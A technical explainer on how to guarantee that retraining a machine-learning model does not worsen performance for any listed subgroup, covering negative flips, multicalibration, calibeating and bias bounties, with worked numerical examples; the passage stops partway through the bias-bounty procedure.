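# Guaranteeing That No Subgroup Gets Worse When a Model Is Retrained

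## What it means for no group to get worse

Organisations that run machine-learning models replace them often. They gather newer data, retrain the model, score it on test examples, and release it if the average score has gone up. The average can go up even when the model gets worse for some of its users or some kinds of input. Researchers in machine learning and statistics have asked whether a developer can rule this out, for which groups, how much data that would take, and how many improvements would go unreleased as a result.

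Suppose two groups make up 90% and 10% of a model's users. The old model is right 80% of the time for both. The new model, which might replace it, is right 85% of the time for the large group and 70% for the small one, so average accuracy rises from 80% to 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 70 = 83.5%. Over 10,000 requests, the large group gains 450 correct answers and the small group loses 100, but a team that looks only at the total sees 350 more correct answers. With the same five-point gain for the large group, the average would still rise if the small group lost anything less than 45 points. If the small group were 1% of users, the average would rise even if the new model got all of that group's requests wrong.

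Hospital data show the same pattern. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, added laboratory results to a model that ranks emergency-department patients by their risk of admission, and compared it with a model retrained on the old inputs alone. Adding the results raised the share of all admitted patients who were ranked in the riskiest 20% of visits from 35.9% to 38.4%. Among admitted patients who had no laboratory results yet, the share fell from 18.8% to 4.2%, or from about 167 patients per test set to 38. The loss appeared in every race, age band, sex and type of insurance that they checked, so a demographic breakdown alone would not have identified missing laboratory results as the source.

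### The requirement, written out

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) defines a group as any set of inputs specified by a yes/no function g(x), which equals 1 if the input x belongs to the group and 0 if it does not. Examples are patients over sixty and photographs taken at night. Groups may overlap. The prevalence of a group, μ(g), is its share of all inputs. A loss function assigns each prediction a number between 0 and 1, given the true answer; the simplest one assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one. The group loss of a model f, L(f, g), is its average loss over the inputs in the group g. In the example above, the small group has prevalence 0.1, and its loss rises from 0.20 to 0.30.

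The demand that no group get worse is then a list of inequalities, one for each group g in a stated family G:

L(new, g) ≤ L(old, g) + τ(g)

The tolerance τ(g) is the largest worsening that the developer will accept for group g. Developers need some tolerance because a finite test set gives only an estimate of a group's loss. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) lets the tolerance differ from group to group. It requires the developer to set each tolerance before looking at the test results, because anyone who has seen the results can choose a tolerance that the model meets. If the tolerance is two points for every group, the new model in the example fails on the small group by eight points.

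The requirement can always be met, because keeping the old model satisfies the inequalities. How much a new model can improve while meeting it is uncertain. The requirement also applies only to groups in the family. A listed group can pass while a smaller set of people inside it does badly, just as the average hid the 10%.

### Demands that sound similar

A stricter requirement applies to individual inputs. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines a "negative flip" as an input that the old model gets right and the new model gets wrong; a positive flip is the reverse. Within any group, the change in accuracy equals the share of positive flips minus the share of negative flips. A new model with no negative flips therefore cannot lower the accuracy of any group, listed or unlisted. But a group's accuracy can rise even when there are negative flips. If a new model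 corrects twelve old mistakes in a group of 100 inputs and makes eight new ones, the group gains four points, but something that used to work is now broken for eight people. The choice of groups determines how strict the requirement is. With a single group that contains everybody, it is the ordinary check on the average. With every input as its own group and zero tolerance, it forbids negative flips (provided each input has one right answer), and about the only sure way to achieve that is to copy the old model wherever it was right.

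Requiring that no group gets worse is different from requiring equal performance across groups, and neither implies the other. If two groups both score 80%, an update that raises them to 85% and 82% makes their performance unequal without harming either group. If the update instead lowers both to 75%, they remain equal but both are worse off. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, found the first pattern when they tested language models on transcripts of a word-guessing game before and after the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. For one model, the first stage of that training raised accuracy on all three dialects tested, by 29.3 points on American English, 20.3 on Nigerian English and 15.2 on Indian English. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1% to as much as 17.1%.

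Even a model that is as accurate as possible for every group will generally not be equally accurate across groups, because some groups' outcomes are harder to predict from the available information. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show this in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*.

The gap between two groups can shrink because the model became worse for one of them. Suppose a screening model catches 90% of cancers in group A and 75% in group B, and an update lowers group A's rate to 78% but leaves group B's unchanged. The gap narrows from 15 points to 3, but the new model misses 120 more of every 1,000 cancers in group A and finds no more in group B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down" and argue that the usual way of reporting fairness conceals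 it by replacing two rates with the difference between them. When they ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a widely used toolkit, with a setting that equalises the rate of correctly identified positives, women's rate rose and men's fell. A developer might defend that trade, but judging it requires seeing both rates. For that reason, Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, report each group's own change alongside the change in the gap.

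The most ambitious of these demands is that every group get the best performance achievable for it. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, ask for a single model whose loss on each listed group is within a small margin of the lowest loss that any model in a comparison class reaches on that group. If the old model is in the class, no listed group gets worse by more than that margin, because the best model in the class for each group does at least as well on it as the old one. The guarantee does not limit how much worse a group can get if the old model is outside the class.

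Judging a new model only by how close each group gets to its lowest achievable error rate can leave a group worse off than under the old model. Suppose the old model errs on 20% of group A and 40% of group B, and the lowest achievable rates are 18% and 10%. The shortfalls, which statisticians call regret, are 2 and 30 points. A new model that errs on 25% of A and 17% of B cuts the worst regret from 30 points to 7, but raises group A's error rate by five points. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) makes the same objection to minimising worst-group regret, and proposes choosing the model whose smallest improvement over a baseline, rescaled for each group, is as large as possible. The baseline is itself a candidate, and its improvement over itself is zero for every group, so the chosen model's smallest improvement cannot be negative and no group ends up above its baseline loss. This guarantee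 applies only to the losses used in the calculation. If those come from a small sample, a group may still do worse in the wider population.

### Why retraining moves errors around

In principle, there need be no conflict. A model is called Bayes optimal if, for each input x, it makes the prediction with the lowest expected loss given everything x reveals. For example, if 70% of patients with a certain record are later admitted, the best yes/no guess for that record is "yes", which is wrong 30% of the time, and no model using the same record can do better. Because a Bayes optimal model is best for each input, it is also best on average over any set of inputs. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that the converse also holds, so a model is Bayes optimal exactly when no other model beats it on any group. Replacing an old model with a Bayes optimal one therefore could not raise any group's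 loss.

This holds only if the input shows which group a person belongs to. Pfohl and colleagues distinguish the best model that uses only a person's features from the best model that also uses group membership. If the same features predict different outcomes in two groups and the input doesn't show which group a person is in, the model's best prediction is a compromise between the two, and a change that helps one group may hurt the other.

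Real models fall short of the optimum, and retraining can make a group worse off because the old and new models fall short in different places. Suppose a classifier can only apply one cutoff to a score between 0 and 100, with scores spread evenly. The true cases start at 50 in group A and at 60 in group B. A cutoff of 60 is perfect for B but wrong for a tenth of A, while a cutoff of 50 is perfect for A but wrong for a tenth of B. If the old training data came mostly from B and the new data come mostly from A, retraining moves the cutoff from 60 to 50, which improves the average but makes B worse off. A separate cutoff for each group would solve this, but no single cutoff is best for both. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (2024) treats this situation as normal for a restricted class of models.

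Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, measured something like this in a small neural network that rewrites online slang as standard words. Rahbar kept the network at 1.49 million parameters and trained it from scratch on one to twelve languages. The score was the share of achievable corrections that the network made, minus the damage it did. English scored 0.384 alone and 0.088 when it shared the network with eleven other languages. The average score over ten languages was highest when the network was trained on two languages, and was about 40% lower at twelve. When the total amount of training data was held constant, the drop was about 52%, so an overall shortage of data does not explain it. The experiment does not show whether the languages had too few parameters, had too little training time each, or interfered with one another. Spanish and Italian,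 which had the fewest examples of words needing correction, did better when trained with other languages than alone, though their scores were still below zero.

Adding training data can raise accuracy for some groups and lower it for others. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one hospital and then added 1,000 from another. At one of the hospitals, every outside source raised accuracy overall and for both White and Black patients, but nearly every source lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". This consistency is limited evidence because all of the comparisons share one baseline and a test set of 400 patients. If the baseline model scored well on a small group by chance, every source would tend to appear to lower that group's accuracy. The more useful result may be that raising a group's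 share of the training data did not reliably raise its accuracy.

The old model may also have been better for some people. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a model for predicting health-insurance coverage whose performance had decayed for one subgroup. Retraining it for everyone repaired its performance on that subgroup but lowered it on another. Using the new model only for the decayed subgroup achieved about the same repair and left everyone else's predictions unchanged.

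Sometimes the developer changes what the model is for. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, retrained an image classifier to recognise additional categories, and its error on the original categories of a standard benchmark, CIFAR-100, rose from 33.3% to 40.4%. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because the classifier now has more wrong labels to choose from for each old image. With language models, the change is often a second round of training on human preferences. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained models on one preference objective and then on another, in four settings. In one setting, safety and helpfulness partly undid each other, and in another, two compatible measures of response quality reinforced each other. A loss on the earlier objective is therefore not inevitable, but it is common enough to check for. The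 examples used in this training also matter. Ryan and colleagues found that all four chat models they tested answered questions in Bengali less well than the base models, by between 0.8% and 12.7%. One of the training sets held 71 Bengali examples among more than a million, and another held none.

Retraining changes which errors a model makes even if the developer changes nothing, because training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network on census income data 50 times. Its overall score barely changed between runs, but the gap in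 error rates between men and women varied widely. They traced most of the variation to the order of the data, and found that predictions for under-represented groups were the least stable. If a small group loses three points after an update, the team should know how much that group's score varies when the model is retrained without changes before blaming the new data.

### Calibration

Many models output a probability instead of a yes or no, and a standard test for them is calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the inputs for which it predicts v, the average outcome is v. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of weather forecasts, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. The table shows 100 such days for an invented forecaster who covers two regions.

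| Days with a 70% forecast | Number of days | Rainy days | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Coast | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Inland | 50 | 25 | 50% |

The forecaster is calibrated overall but badly wrong in both regions. Multicalibration requires calibration to hold, up to a small error, within every group in a chosen family.

Calibration alone does not make a model good. A forecaster who announces the yearly average every morning is calibrated but useless. Pfohl and colleagues note that every Bayes optimal model is calibrated, but the reverse is not always true.

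It does not settle whether a group has got worse, either. In the hospital study, the model retrained on the old inputs gave patients without laboratory results an average admission risk of 33.9%, although only 22.7% of them were admitted. The model with laboratory data gave them an average of 26.7%, and Siddappa and colleagues found that calibration error for these patients fell from 0.112 to 0.040. But the lower scores put fewer of them on the alert list, and the model was no better than before at identifying which of them were ill, so the list caught a much smaller share of the group's sick patients. The drop was about the same when a fixed risk cutoff replaced the fixed number of places on the list. Whether the group got worse therefore depends on the measure, and the inequalities above have no meaning until someone has chosen the loss.

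### A promise about a method and a certificate for a model

Assurances that no group will get worse come in two kinds, which support different claims. Rothblum and Yona's result concerns a training method and applies before any model is trained. If the data meet certain conditions, the method will very probably return a model that is close to the best in its comparison class on every listed group. In the version that Globus-Harris and colleagues use, the allowed gap, or slack, for a group is ε/μ(g), a small constant divided by the group's prevalence, so it is larger for smaller groups. With ε = 0.01, the model may do about 1.1 points worse than the comparison model on the large group in the opening example, and ten points worse on the small group. The small group lost exactly ten points in that example, so a guarantee of this form can hold despite that loss.

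A certificate applies to one finished model, however it was trained. Zhang and colleagues take a new model that the developer has promised not to alter and score it and the old model on the same fresh examples. They release the new model only if the evidence shows that every listed group is within its tolerance. Otherwise they keep the old model. They set a limit, say 5%, on the probability that this procedure releases a model that breaches a tolerance.

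That 5% limits how often the procedure would approve a harmful model over many repetitions. It does not mean that a released model has a 95% chance of being safe. If a careless team submitted 100 harmful models, each with its own fresh test data, about five at most would pass on average, and every model the team released would be harmful. The certificate also doesn't cover individual predictions, groups that nobody listed, or what happens once the population of users changes.

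## What multicalibration guarantees about a new model

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to protect people whom a group's average can misrepresent. In one example, a lender's model gives everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low chance of repaying a loan. The score may match the community's average, but it shuts out the members who would have repaid. If a simple function of the application data can identify those members, a multicalibrated model must score them correctly too.

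Multicalibration guarantees that a new model does no worse than the old one on any listed group, provided the developer adds the old model's predictions to the list of groups. Without that addition, the new model can do worse even on a listed group. The guarantee covers squared error and the total loss from many kinds of decision.

### The definition

Suppose a model f predicts the probability of an outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Noarov and Roth (2023), in *The Scope of Multicalibration*, write the condition as follows. For every group g in the family and every value v that the model predicts,

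E[y | f(x) = v, g(x) = 1] = v

Here E is the average over the inputs that satisfy the conditions after the bar. We call the members of one group who receive the same prediction a "cell". A model is multicalibrated when the average outcome in every cell equals the cell's prediction.

Nobody can verify exact equality from finite data, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allow an error α. The average outcome in a cell may differ from v by up to α, and up to a share α of each group may be in cells where the difference is larger. They measure the error relative to the size of the cell. If they measured it relative to the whole population, a model could give thousands of distinct predictions, each to a few people, and still meet the definition while being badly wrong on all of them.

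Other papers use a single number per group, the average squared gap over its cells:

K(f, g) = Σ_v Pr[f(x) = v | g(x) = 1] × (v − E[y | f(x) = v, g(x) = 1])²

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) requires K(f, g) to be at most α/μ(g), which is again looser for small groups. With α = 0.001, a group that makes up 10% of inputs can have a K of up to 0.01, or a typical gap of 10 percentage points. A group that makes up 1% can have a K of up to 0.1, or a typical gap of about 32 points.

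Multiaccuracy, a weaker condition, requires only that the average prediction in each group match the group's average outcome. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an example in which everyone in a group has a risk of one half, and the model predicts 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest. The average prediction is exactly right, but every individual prediction is off by 0.5. Noarov and Roth describe a hierarchy of conditions with multiaccuracy at the bottom and multicalibration at the top. Multiaccuracy takes fewer examples to achieve than multicalibration.

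Multicalibration also applies to some predictions other than probabilities. Noarov and Roth prove that, under mild conditions, a statistic can be multicalibrated only if predicting it minimises some loss function. Means and quantiles meet this requirement, so a model can be multicalibrated for average delivery time or for the time that 90% of deliveries beat. Variance does not meet it on its own. Suppose one kind of input always has outcome 0 and another always has outcome 1. Each has a variance of zero, but pooling them in equal numbers gives a variance of 0.25, so a model that correctly predicted zero variance for both would look miscalibrated.

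How strict the condition is depends on the family of groups. If every input is its own group, only the Bayes optimal model satisfies it. But the condition can be weak even with many groups if they aren't relevant. Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* that a model predicting the overall average for everybody is approximately multicalibrated on even a very large number of randomly chosen groups, because each group has roughly the same average outcome.

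### The patching algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm that produces a multicalibrated model by repeated small corrections:

1. Start with some predictions (theirs are 0.5 for everyone) and divide the range from 0 to 1 into narrow intervals.
2. For each group and each interval, compare the average outcome with the average prediction. Skip cells too small to measure.
3. If the gap in a cell is too large, add it to every prediction in the cell, keeping the results between 0 and 1.
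4. Go through the list again, and stop after a full pass that changes nothing.

Repeat passes are necessary because a correction for one group moves people into different cells of the other groups they belong to. For each new input, the finished model runs the starting model and then applies the list of corrections in order.

The algorithm stops because each correction lowers the overall squared error, the average of (f − y)². Take a cell that holds a share w of all inputs, with prediction v and average outcome u. Moving the prediction from v to u changes a person's squared error by

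(v − y)² − (u − y)² = (v − u)(v + u − 2y)

Since y averages u in the cell, the right-hand side averages (v − u)². The overall squared error therefore falls by w(v − u)². A correction happens only when the cell is large enough and the gap wide enough, so each one reduces the error by at least a fixed amount. Squared error cannot go below zero, so the number of corrections is limited. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues put the limit on the order of 1/(α³λγ), where λ is the width of the intervals and γ is the prevalence of the smallest group. If α, λ and γ are all 0.1, the limit is on the order of 100,000 corrections.

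Several later methods also rely on the fact that a multicalibration violation means the model can be improved. Fedorova and colleagues describe a greedy version of the algorithm, which always corrects the cell whose correction lowers squared error most. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026) has a similar result for boosting, which builds a model by adding together many small ones. If the model violates multicalibration on a group, adding one more small model lowers the loss by an amount that depends on the size of the violation. *MCGrad* (2025) applies this kind of boosting to web-scale data.

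### A correction can hurt an overlapping group

Total squared error falls, but it may rise for some people inside the corrected cell. Suppose groups A and B overlap, and the starting model is the old model now in use. The table shows the true outcome rate for three sets of people, with their predictions before and after one correction to group A.

| Membership | People | True rate | Old prediction | After correcting A |
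|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 800 | 0.675 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| A and B | 200 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B only | 600 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Group A has 1,000 members, all with a prediction of 0.5, and 600 of them have the outcome. The algorithm raises all 1,000 predictions to 0.6, which lowers their average squared error by 0.01. But 200 of them also belong to group B, and the true rate among those 200 is 0.3. Their prediction was already too high, so the change raises their squared bias, the squared gap between prediction and true rate, from 0.04 to 0.09.

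The next pass doesn't repair this, even though B is on the list too, because B has another 600 members with the prediction 0.6, and their true rate is 0.7. Together with those 200 people, they make 800, of whom 60 + 420 = 480 have the outcome, which is exactly 60%. Both groups therefore pass the check and the algorithm stops, although the average squared bias in B has risen from 0.0175 to 0.03. The greedy version ends in the same place because correcting A gives the largest immediate gain.

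So a developer can start from the old model, list group B, run the algorithm to completion, and still leave B worse off.

### Calibrated and worse

The loss to B came from two errors that cancelled. A new model can make larger errors that also cancel. Suppose a group contains equal numbers of people with a risk of 0.1 and people with a risk of 0.9. The old model predicts each person's risk correctly, so its expected squared error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for everyone, all of it due to chance. The new model predicts 0.5 for everyone in the group. Half of them have the outcome, so the new model is calibrated on the group, but its squared error is 0.25. If the predictions are converted to yes or no, the error rate rises from 10% to 50%.

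A standard decomposition of squared error explains the gap. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, write squared error as calibration error plus refinement, which is the average variance of the outcomes among inputs that share a prediction. (Lower refinement is better, despite the name.) Both models in the example have zero calibration error, but refinement is 0.09 for the old model and 0.25 for the new one, because the new model gives both kinds of people the same prediction. Multicalibration limits calibration error in each listed group, but it does not limit refinement unless a listed group separates those two kinds of people.

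Multicalibration rules out one kind of harm. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, consider doctors who treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. If the predictions are calibrated within a group, using the model is at least as good for that group as treating everybody or nobody. Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, explains this using event rates. A model beats treating nobody when the patients it flags have an event rate above the threshold, and it beats treating everybody when those it doesn't flag have a rate below it.

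That is a low bar for an update. Suppose treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 0.2, which means that a missed case does four times as much harm as an unnecessary treatment. Count each unnecessary treatment as one unit of harm. Per 100 members of the example group, the old model leads to 5 unnecessary treatments and 5 missed cases, for a total harm of 5 + 20 = 25. The new model puts everyone above the threshold and leads to 50 unnecessary treatments, for a total harm of 50. This is no worse than treating everybody without a model, but it is twice the harm of the old model.

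### Adding the old model to the list

To fix this, the developer also requires calibration on the set of members of g for whom the old model predicted a, for every group g and every predicted value a. The new model must then be calibrated in every joint cell, which is the set of people who share a group, an old prediction and a new prediction.

Let h be the old prediction and f the new one. Writing h − y as (h − f) + (f − y) and squaring gives

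(h − y)² − (f − y)² = (h − f)² + 2(h − f)(f − y)

The left-hand side is the old model's squared error minus the new model's for one person. Within a joint cell, h − f is the same for everyone, and f − y averages zero because the new model is calibrated there. The last term therefore averages zero in each cell, and so over the whole group. What remains is

L(old, g) − L(new, g) = E[(h − f)² | g(x) = 1]

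Under this formula, the group's squared error falls by the average squared difference between the two models' predictions in that group. That average cannot be negative, so the error cannot rise.

This requirement rules out both of the earlier failures. The model that predicted 0.5 for everyone violates it because the people to whom the old model gave 0.1 have an average outcome of 0.1. In the overlapping-groups example, the 800 members of B are now split into two cells, the 200 to whom the old model gave 0.5 and the 600 to whom it gave 0.6. Their actual rates are 0.3 and 0.7, respectively. Correcting each cell separately reduces B's squared bias from 0.0175 to zero.

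Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved a version of this result in their original paper. They add the old model's level sets (the sets of people who share an old prediction) to the list without intersecting them with the groups. Their guarantee therefore covers the whole population and each level set, but not group B, which needs the intersections. It allows squared error to rise by up to 4α + λ. With α and λ both at 0.01, that is 0.05, more than half of the old model's 0.09 in the example above.

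That bound is pessimistic. If the new model's prediction in a joint cell is off by e, the old squared error in the cell minus the new one is (h − f)² + 2(h − f)e, which equals (h − f + e)² − e² and so is at least −e². The group's squared error can therefore rise by at most the average of e² over its joint cells. If every cell is accurate to within 0.01, the rise is at most 0.0001. Foster and Hart (2026) obtain the same bound in *Proper Calibeating* from the decomposition into calibration and refinement. The original paper's looser allowance also covers the rounding of old predictions into intervals and the share α of people whom the definition exempts.

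Small groups get a weaker guarantee under the tolerance that Fedorova and colleagues use. Applying α/μ to each finer set and adding up gives a maximum rise in squared error of mα/μ(g), where m is the number of distinct old predictions. With ten old predictions and α = 0.0001, squared error could rise by up to 0.01 for a group that makes up 10% of the population, and by up to 0.1 for a group that makes up 1%. The second figure exceeds the old model's entire squared error in the example.

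The condition also has practical drawbacks. Twenty groups, ten old predictions and ten new ones make 2,000 joint cells, each of which needs enough examples to measure an average. If the developer enforces the condition by patching, the corrections depend on the old model's predictions, so the old model has to keep running alongside the new one.

### Beating the old model by its calibration error

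Foster and Hart reached a similar guarantee by studying forecasting. A low calibration error is weak evidence of skill. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes that a randomised strategy can achieve it with no knowledge of what generates the outcomes. Foster and Hart instead identify a forecaster's expertise with the refinement term, which reflects how well the forecaster sorts days into different kinds. They asked whether a forecaster could gain calibration without losing that expertise, and called doing so "calibeating". Apart from a small allowance, the new forecaster's squared error must be no higher than the old forecaster's refinement term, which is equivalent to beating the old squared error by at least the old calibration error.

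A simple method corrects the old forecaster's numbers. Each time the old forecaster gives a forecast, the new one looks up the earlier days with that same forecast and predicts the share of them on which the event happened. For the forecaster who gave 70% both on the coast and inland, the method changes nothing when applied to the two regions together. When it is applied to each region separately, the new forecasts settle near 90% on the coast and 50% inland, and squared error falls by about 0.04 in both.

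Lee, Noarov and colleagues (2022) define doing this for every listed group as "multicalibeating" and achieve it in *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization*. They take a list of groups and a list of existing forecasters, and run a multicalibration algorithm on the groups and on every intersection of a group with a forecaster's level set. The result is calibrated on every group and, up to an error term, matches the refinement of the best forecaster on the list for that group, which may differ from group to group. Adding more old models to the list increases the calibration error only slightly, since the error grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of sets.

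Their setting is also more demanding than ordinary retraining. Predictions come one at a time, and an adversary may choose the outcomes, so the result holds even if the future doesn't resemble the past. But it covers only average performance over a long run of predictions in which the model keeps learning from the outcomes, so it doesn't apply to a model that is trained once and then frozen. Over T predictions, the error term shrinks only for groups that appear in more than a 1/√T share of them, which is one in a thousand when T is a million.

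Globus-Harris and colleagues describe the connection without using level sets of the old model. They replace the list of groups with a class of models that is closed under rescaling and shifting, and extend the definition of multicalibration to match. They prove that a model f is multicalibrated with respect to the class exactly when, for every value v, no model in the class has a lower squared error than f on the inputs where f predicts v. Suppose the new model f is multicalibrated and the class contains, for each group and each v, a hybrid that uses the old model's prediction inside the group and v outside it. On the inputs where f predicts v, the hybrid's squared error is no lower than f's. The hybrid and f make the same predictions on those inputs outside the group, so the old model's squared error on those inside the group is no lower than f's.

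They also show when multicalibration is enough without any reference to an old model. For any part of the population where the true average outcome varies, the class of models must contain one that beats the best constant prediction there. Multicalibration with respect to such a class implies Bayes optimality, so no old model could have been better on any group. Few developers could be confident that their class meets this condition.

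A developer who cares only about squared error can more simply compare the two models' squared errors in each group on test data, which takes one comparison per group instead of checks on thousands of cells. Calibration on joint cells is worth the extra work because it also covers loss functions chosen later.

### From squared error to the cost of decisions

A fall in squared error does not guarantee better decisions, even if both models are perfectly calibrated. Foster and Hart (in the 2026 paper) construct ten periods that show this. Taking the outcome to be rain, the periods are:

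| Days | Old forecast | New forecast | Rainy days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 20% | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 80% | 50% | 3 |
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 0 |

The old forecaster predicts a 20% chance of rain on five days, one of which is rainy, and 80% on five days, four of which are. The new forecaster correctly forecasts 0% or 100% on four days and 50% on the other six, half of which are rainy. Squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.15, but someone who only needs to know whether to expect rain would be wrong on two days with the old forecasts and on three with the new ones. Foster and Hart make the point with a different measure, the spherical score, which worsens slightly from 0.1754 to 0.1757.

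The new forecaster is calibrated overall but not on the joint cells, which group days by both their old and new forecasts. It never rained on the three days with an old forecast of 20% and a new one of 50%, so calibration on that cell would have required a forecast of 0%.

When the new model passes on every joint cell, no such reversal can happen. Each model gives everyone in a joint cell the same number, so a decision-maker who follows either model takes the same action for everyone in the cell. The new model's number is the true rate in the cell, so the best action for that number has the lowest total loss of any single action, including the old model's. The group's total loss is the sum over its cells, so it cannot rise, whatever loss is assigned to each kind of mistake. Foster and Hart also show that a decision-maker who has the new prediction can ignore the old one without doing any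 worse.

The result holds for every bounded proper scoring rule, meaning any loss of limited size for which predicting the true probability is best. The logarithmic loss, a common choice for training neural networks, has no upper limit, so the theorem doesn't cover it. When calibration is only approximate, the general result also gives a weaker guarantee than the one for squared error. For a decision that flips at a cutoff, the allowance grows with the square root of the calibration error. A calibration error of 0.0001 gives an allowance of about 0.01 on a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, compared with 0.0001 for squared error.

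Small prediction errors matter most near the cutoff for a decision. Rothblum and Yona describe a treatment worth giving when the risk is above 5%, because the benefit of treating a true case is 19 times the harm of treating a healthy person. A patient with a predicted risk of 4% should go untreated if the prediction is exactly right, but treatment may be better if the prediction could be somewhat too low. They derive the cutoff that minimises the worst possible regret for a given amount of miscalibration. It differs from the usual cutoff when the harms of the two kinds of error are unequal enough.

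Omniprediction is the wider aim of training one predictor that can do about as well as any model in a class under many different losses, with each user converting the predictions into actions afterwards. Foster and Hart list it as related work. It is attractive for an update because one hospital may use a risk score to order a cheap test and another to schedule surgery, and the developer may not know either hospital's loss.

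### Missed cases, false alarms and free text

The guarantee covers the total loss from decisions, which can fall even as one kind of mistake becomes more common. Suppose the old model gives 200 patients in a group a risk of 0.2, and doctors treat anyone above 0.1. They treat all 200, including the 40 who are ill. The new model correctly splits the group into 100 patients with a risk of 0.05 and 100 with a risk of 0.35. Doctors now treat only the higher-risk 100, so they spare 95 healthy people an unnecessary treatment but miss 5 who are ill.

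At a threshold of 0.1, a missed case counts as much as nine unnecessary treatments, so the five misses are equivalent to 45 unnecessary treatments, while the change avoids 95. Squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.1375. The new model is calibrated on every joint cell and better by both measures, but the share of ill patients who get treatment has dropped from 100% to 87.5%. Net benefit is a standard measure that subtracts a weighted count of false positives from the number of true positives. Hoessly makes the related point that two models can have the same net benefit with different numbers of true and false positives. A developer who has promised that no group will see more missed cases therefore needs to check missed cases directly.

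Multicalibration also does not equalise error rates between groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine ten days of forecasts for two cities, with an 80% chance of rain every day in one and 20% in the other. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If any forecast above 50% counts as predicting rain, both dry days in the first city are false alarms, while the second city has none. They attribute this difference to uncertainty, since nothing known in advance distinguished the dry days from the wet ones.

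The argument about costs also assumes that each person's treatment depends only on that person's prediction. This assumption fails for a list with a fixed number of places, because a patient who moves onto it pushes another off.

The definition does not cover a chatbot's written answers, because a paragraph of text is not a prediction v that can be compared with an average outcome. A developer can instead calibrate a separate score for how likely an answer is to be correct. Fedorova and colleagues do this for Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, and leave the model that writes the answers unchanged. They first calibrated the score on each topic, which left errors that cancelled out within a topic. Among answers about computer security with a score of 70–80%, the average score was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were right. But only 50.0% were right when the model had compared several plausible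 answers in its written reasoning, against 90.6% of the rest. Adding groups based on features of the reasoning lowered the score's squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% across four question-answering benchmarks.

A better confidence score helps users judge more accurately which answers to trust, but it doesn't limit how bad the answers can get. For example, if a new language model answers 60% of medical questions correctly and the old one answered 80% correctly, a score of 60% on every medical answer is still perfectly calibrated.

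## Patching a deployed model without raising error on listed groups

A developer can correct a model on one group without retraining it. If a second model does better on that group, a short rule can send the group's inputs to the second model and all other inputs to the first. In their paper on bias bounties, Globus-Harris and colleagues turn this rule into a procedure for updating a model repeatedly. The procedure works with any loss between 0 and 1 and, unlike multicalibration, does not require predictions to be probabilities. In principle, it could cover a chatbot's written answers, provided someone can score them.

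The procedure lowers the model's total loss at every update and keeps each listed group close to the best result it has ever had. This guarantee depends on the group's size, and it is weak for small groups unless the developer has a very large amount of test data.

### Entries in a bias bounty

Software companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws. Bias bounties reward people who find groups on which a model does badly. Kucenko, Dennler and He searched for such programmes in late 2024 and found five (*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, 2025). American organisations ran all of them, as time-limited contests with prize pools of $7,000 to $24,000. Twitter held the first in 2021, giving entrants a week to find harms in a tool that cropped photographs for previews. Entrants submitted written reports with code, and four judges scored them.

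Globus-Harris and colleagues propose a bounty in which software checks each entry and installs the fix. Each entry consists of a function g that picks out a group and a model h that does better on that group than the current model f. The developer can apply g to fresh data to see whether the problem is general or limited to a few collected examples. The model h shows that improvement on the group is possible, which it may not be for some groups, such as blurry photographs.

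The developer scores f and h on held-out data, meaning labelled examples that the entrants have not seen. The improvement on the group is Δ = L(f, g) − L(h, g). The developer chooses a small number ε and accepts the entry if μ(g) × Δ, measured on the held-out data, is at least 3ε/4. With ε = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0075, so the improvement must be at least 7.5 percentage points for a group with 10% prevalence and at least 75 for a group with 1% prevalence.

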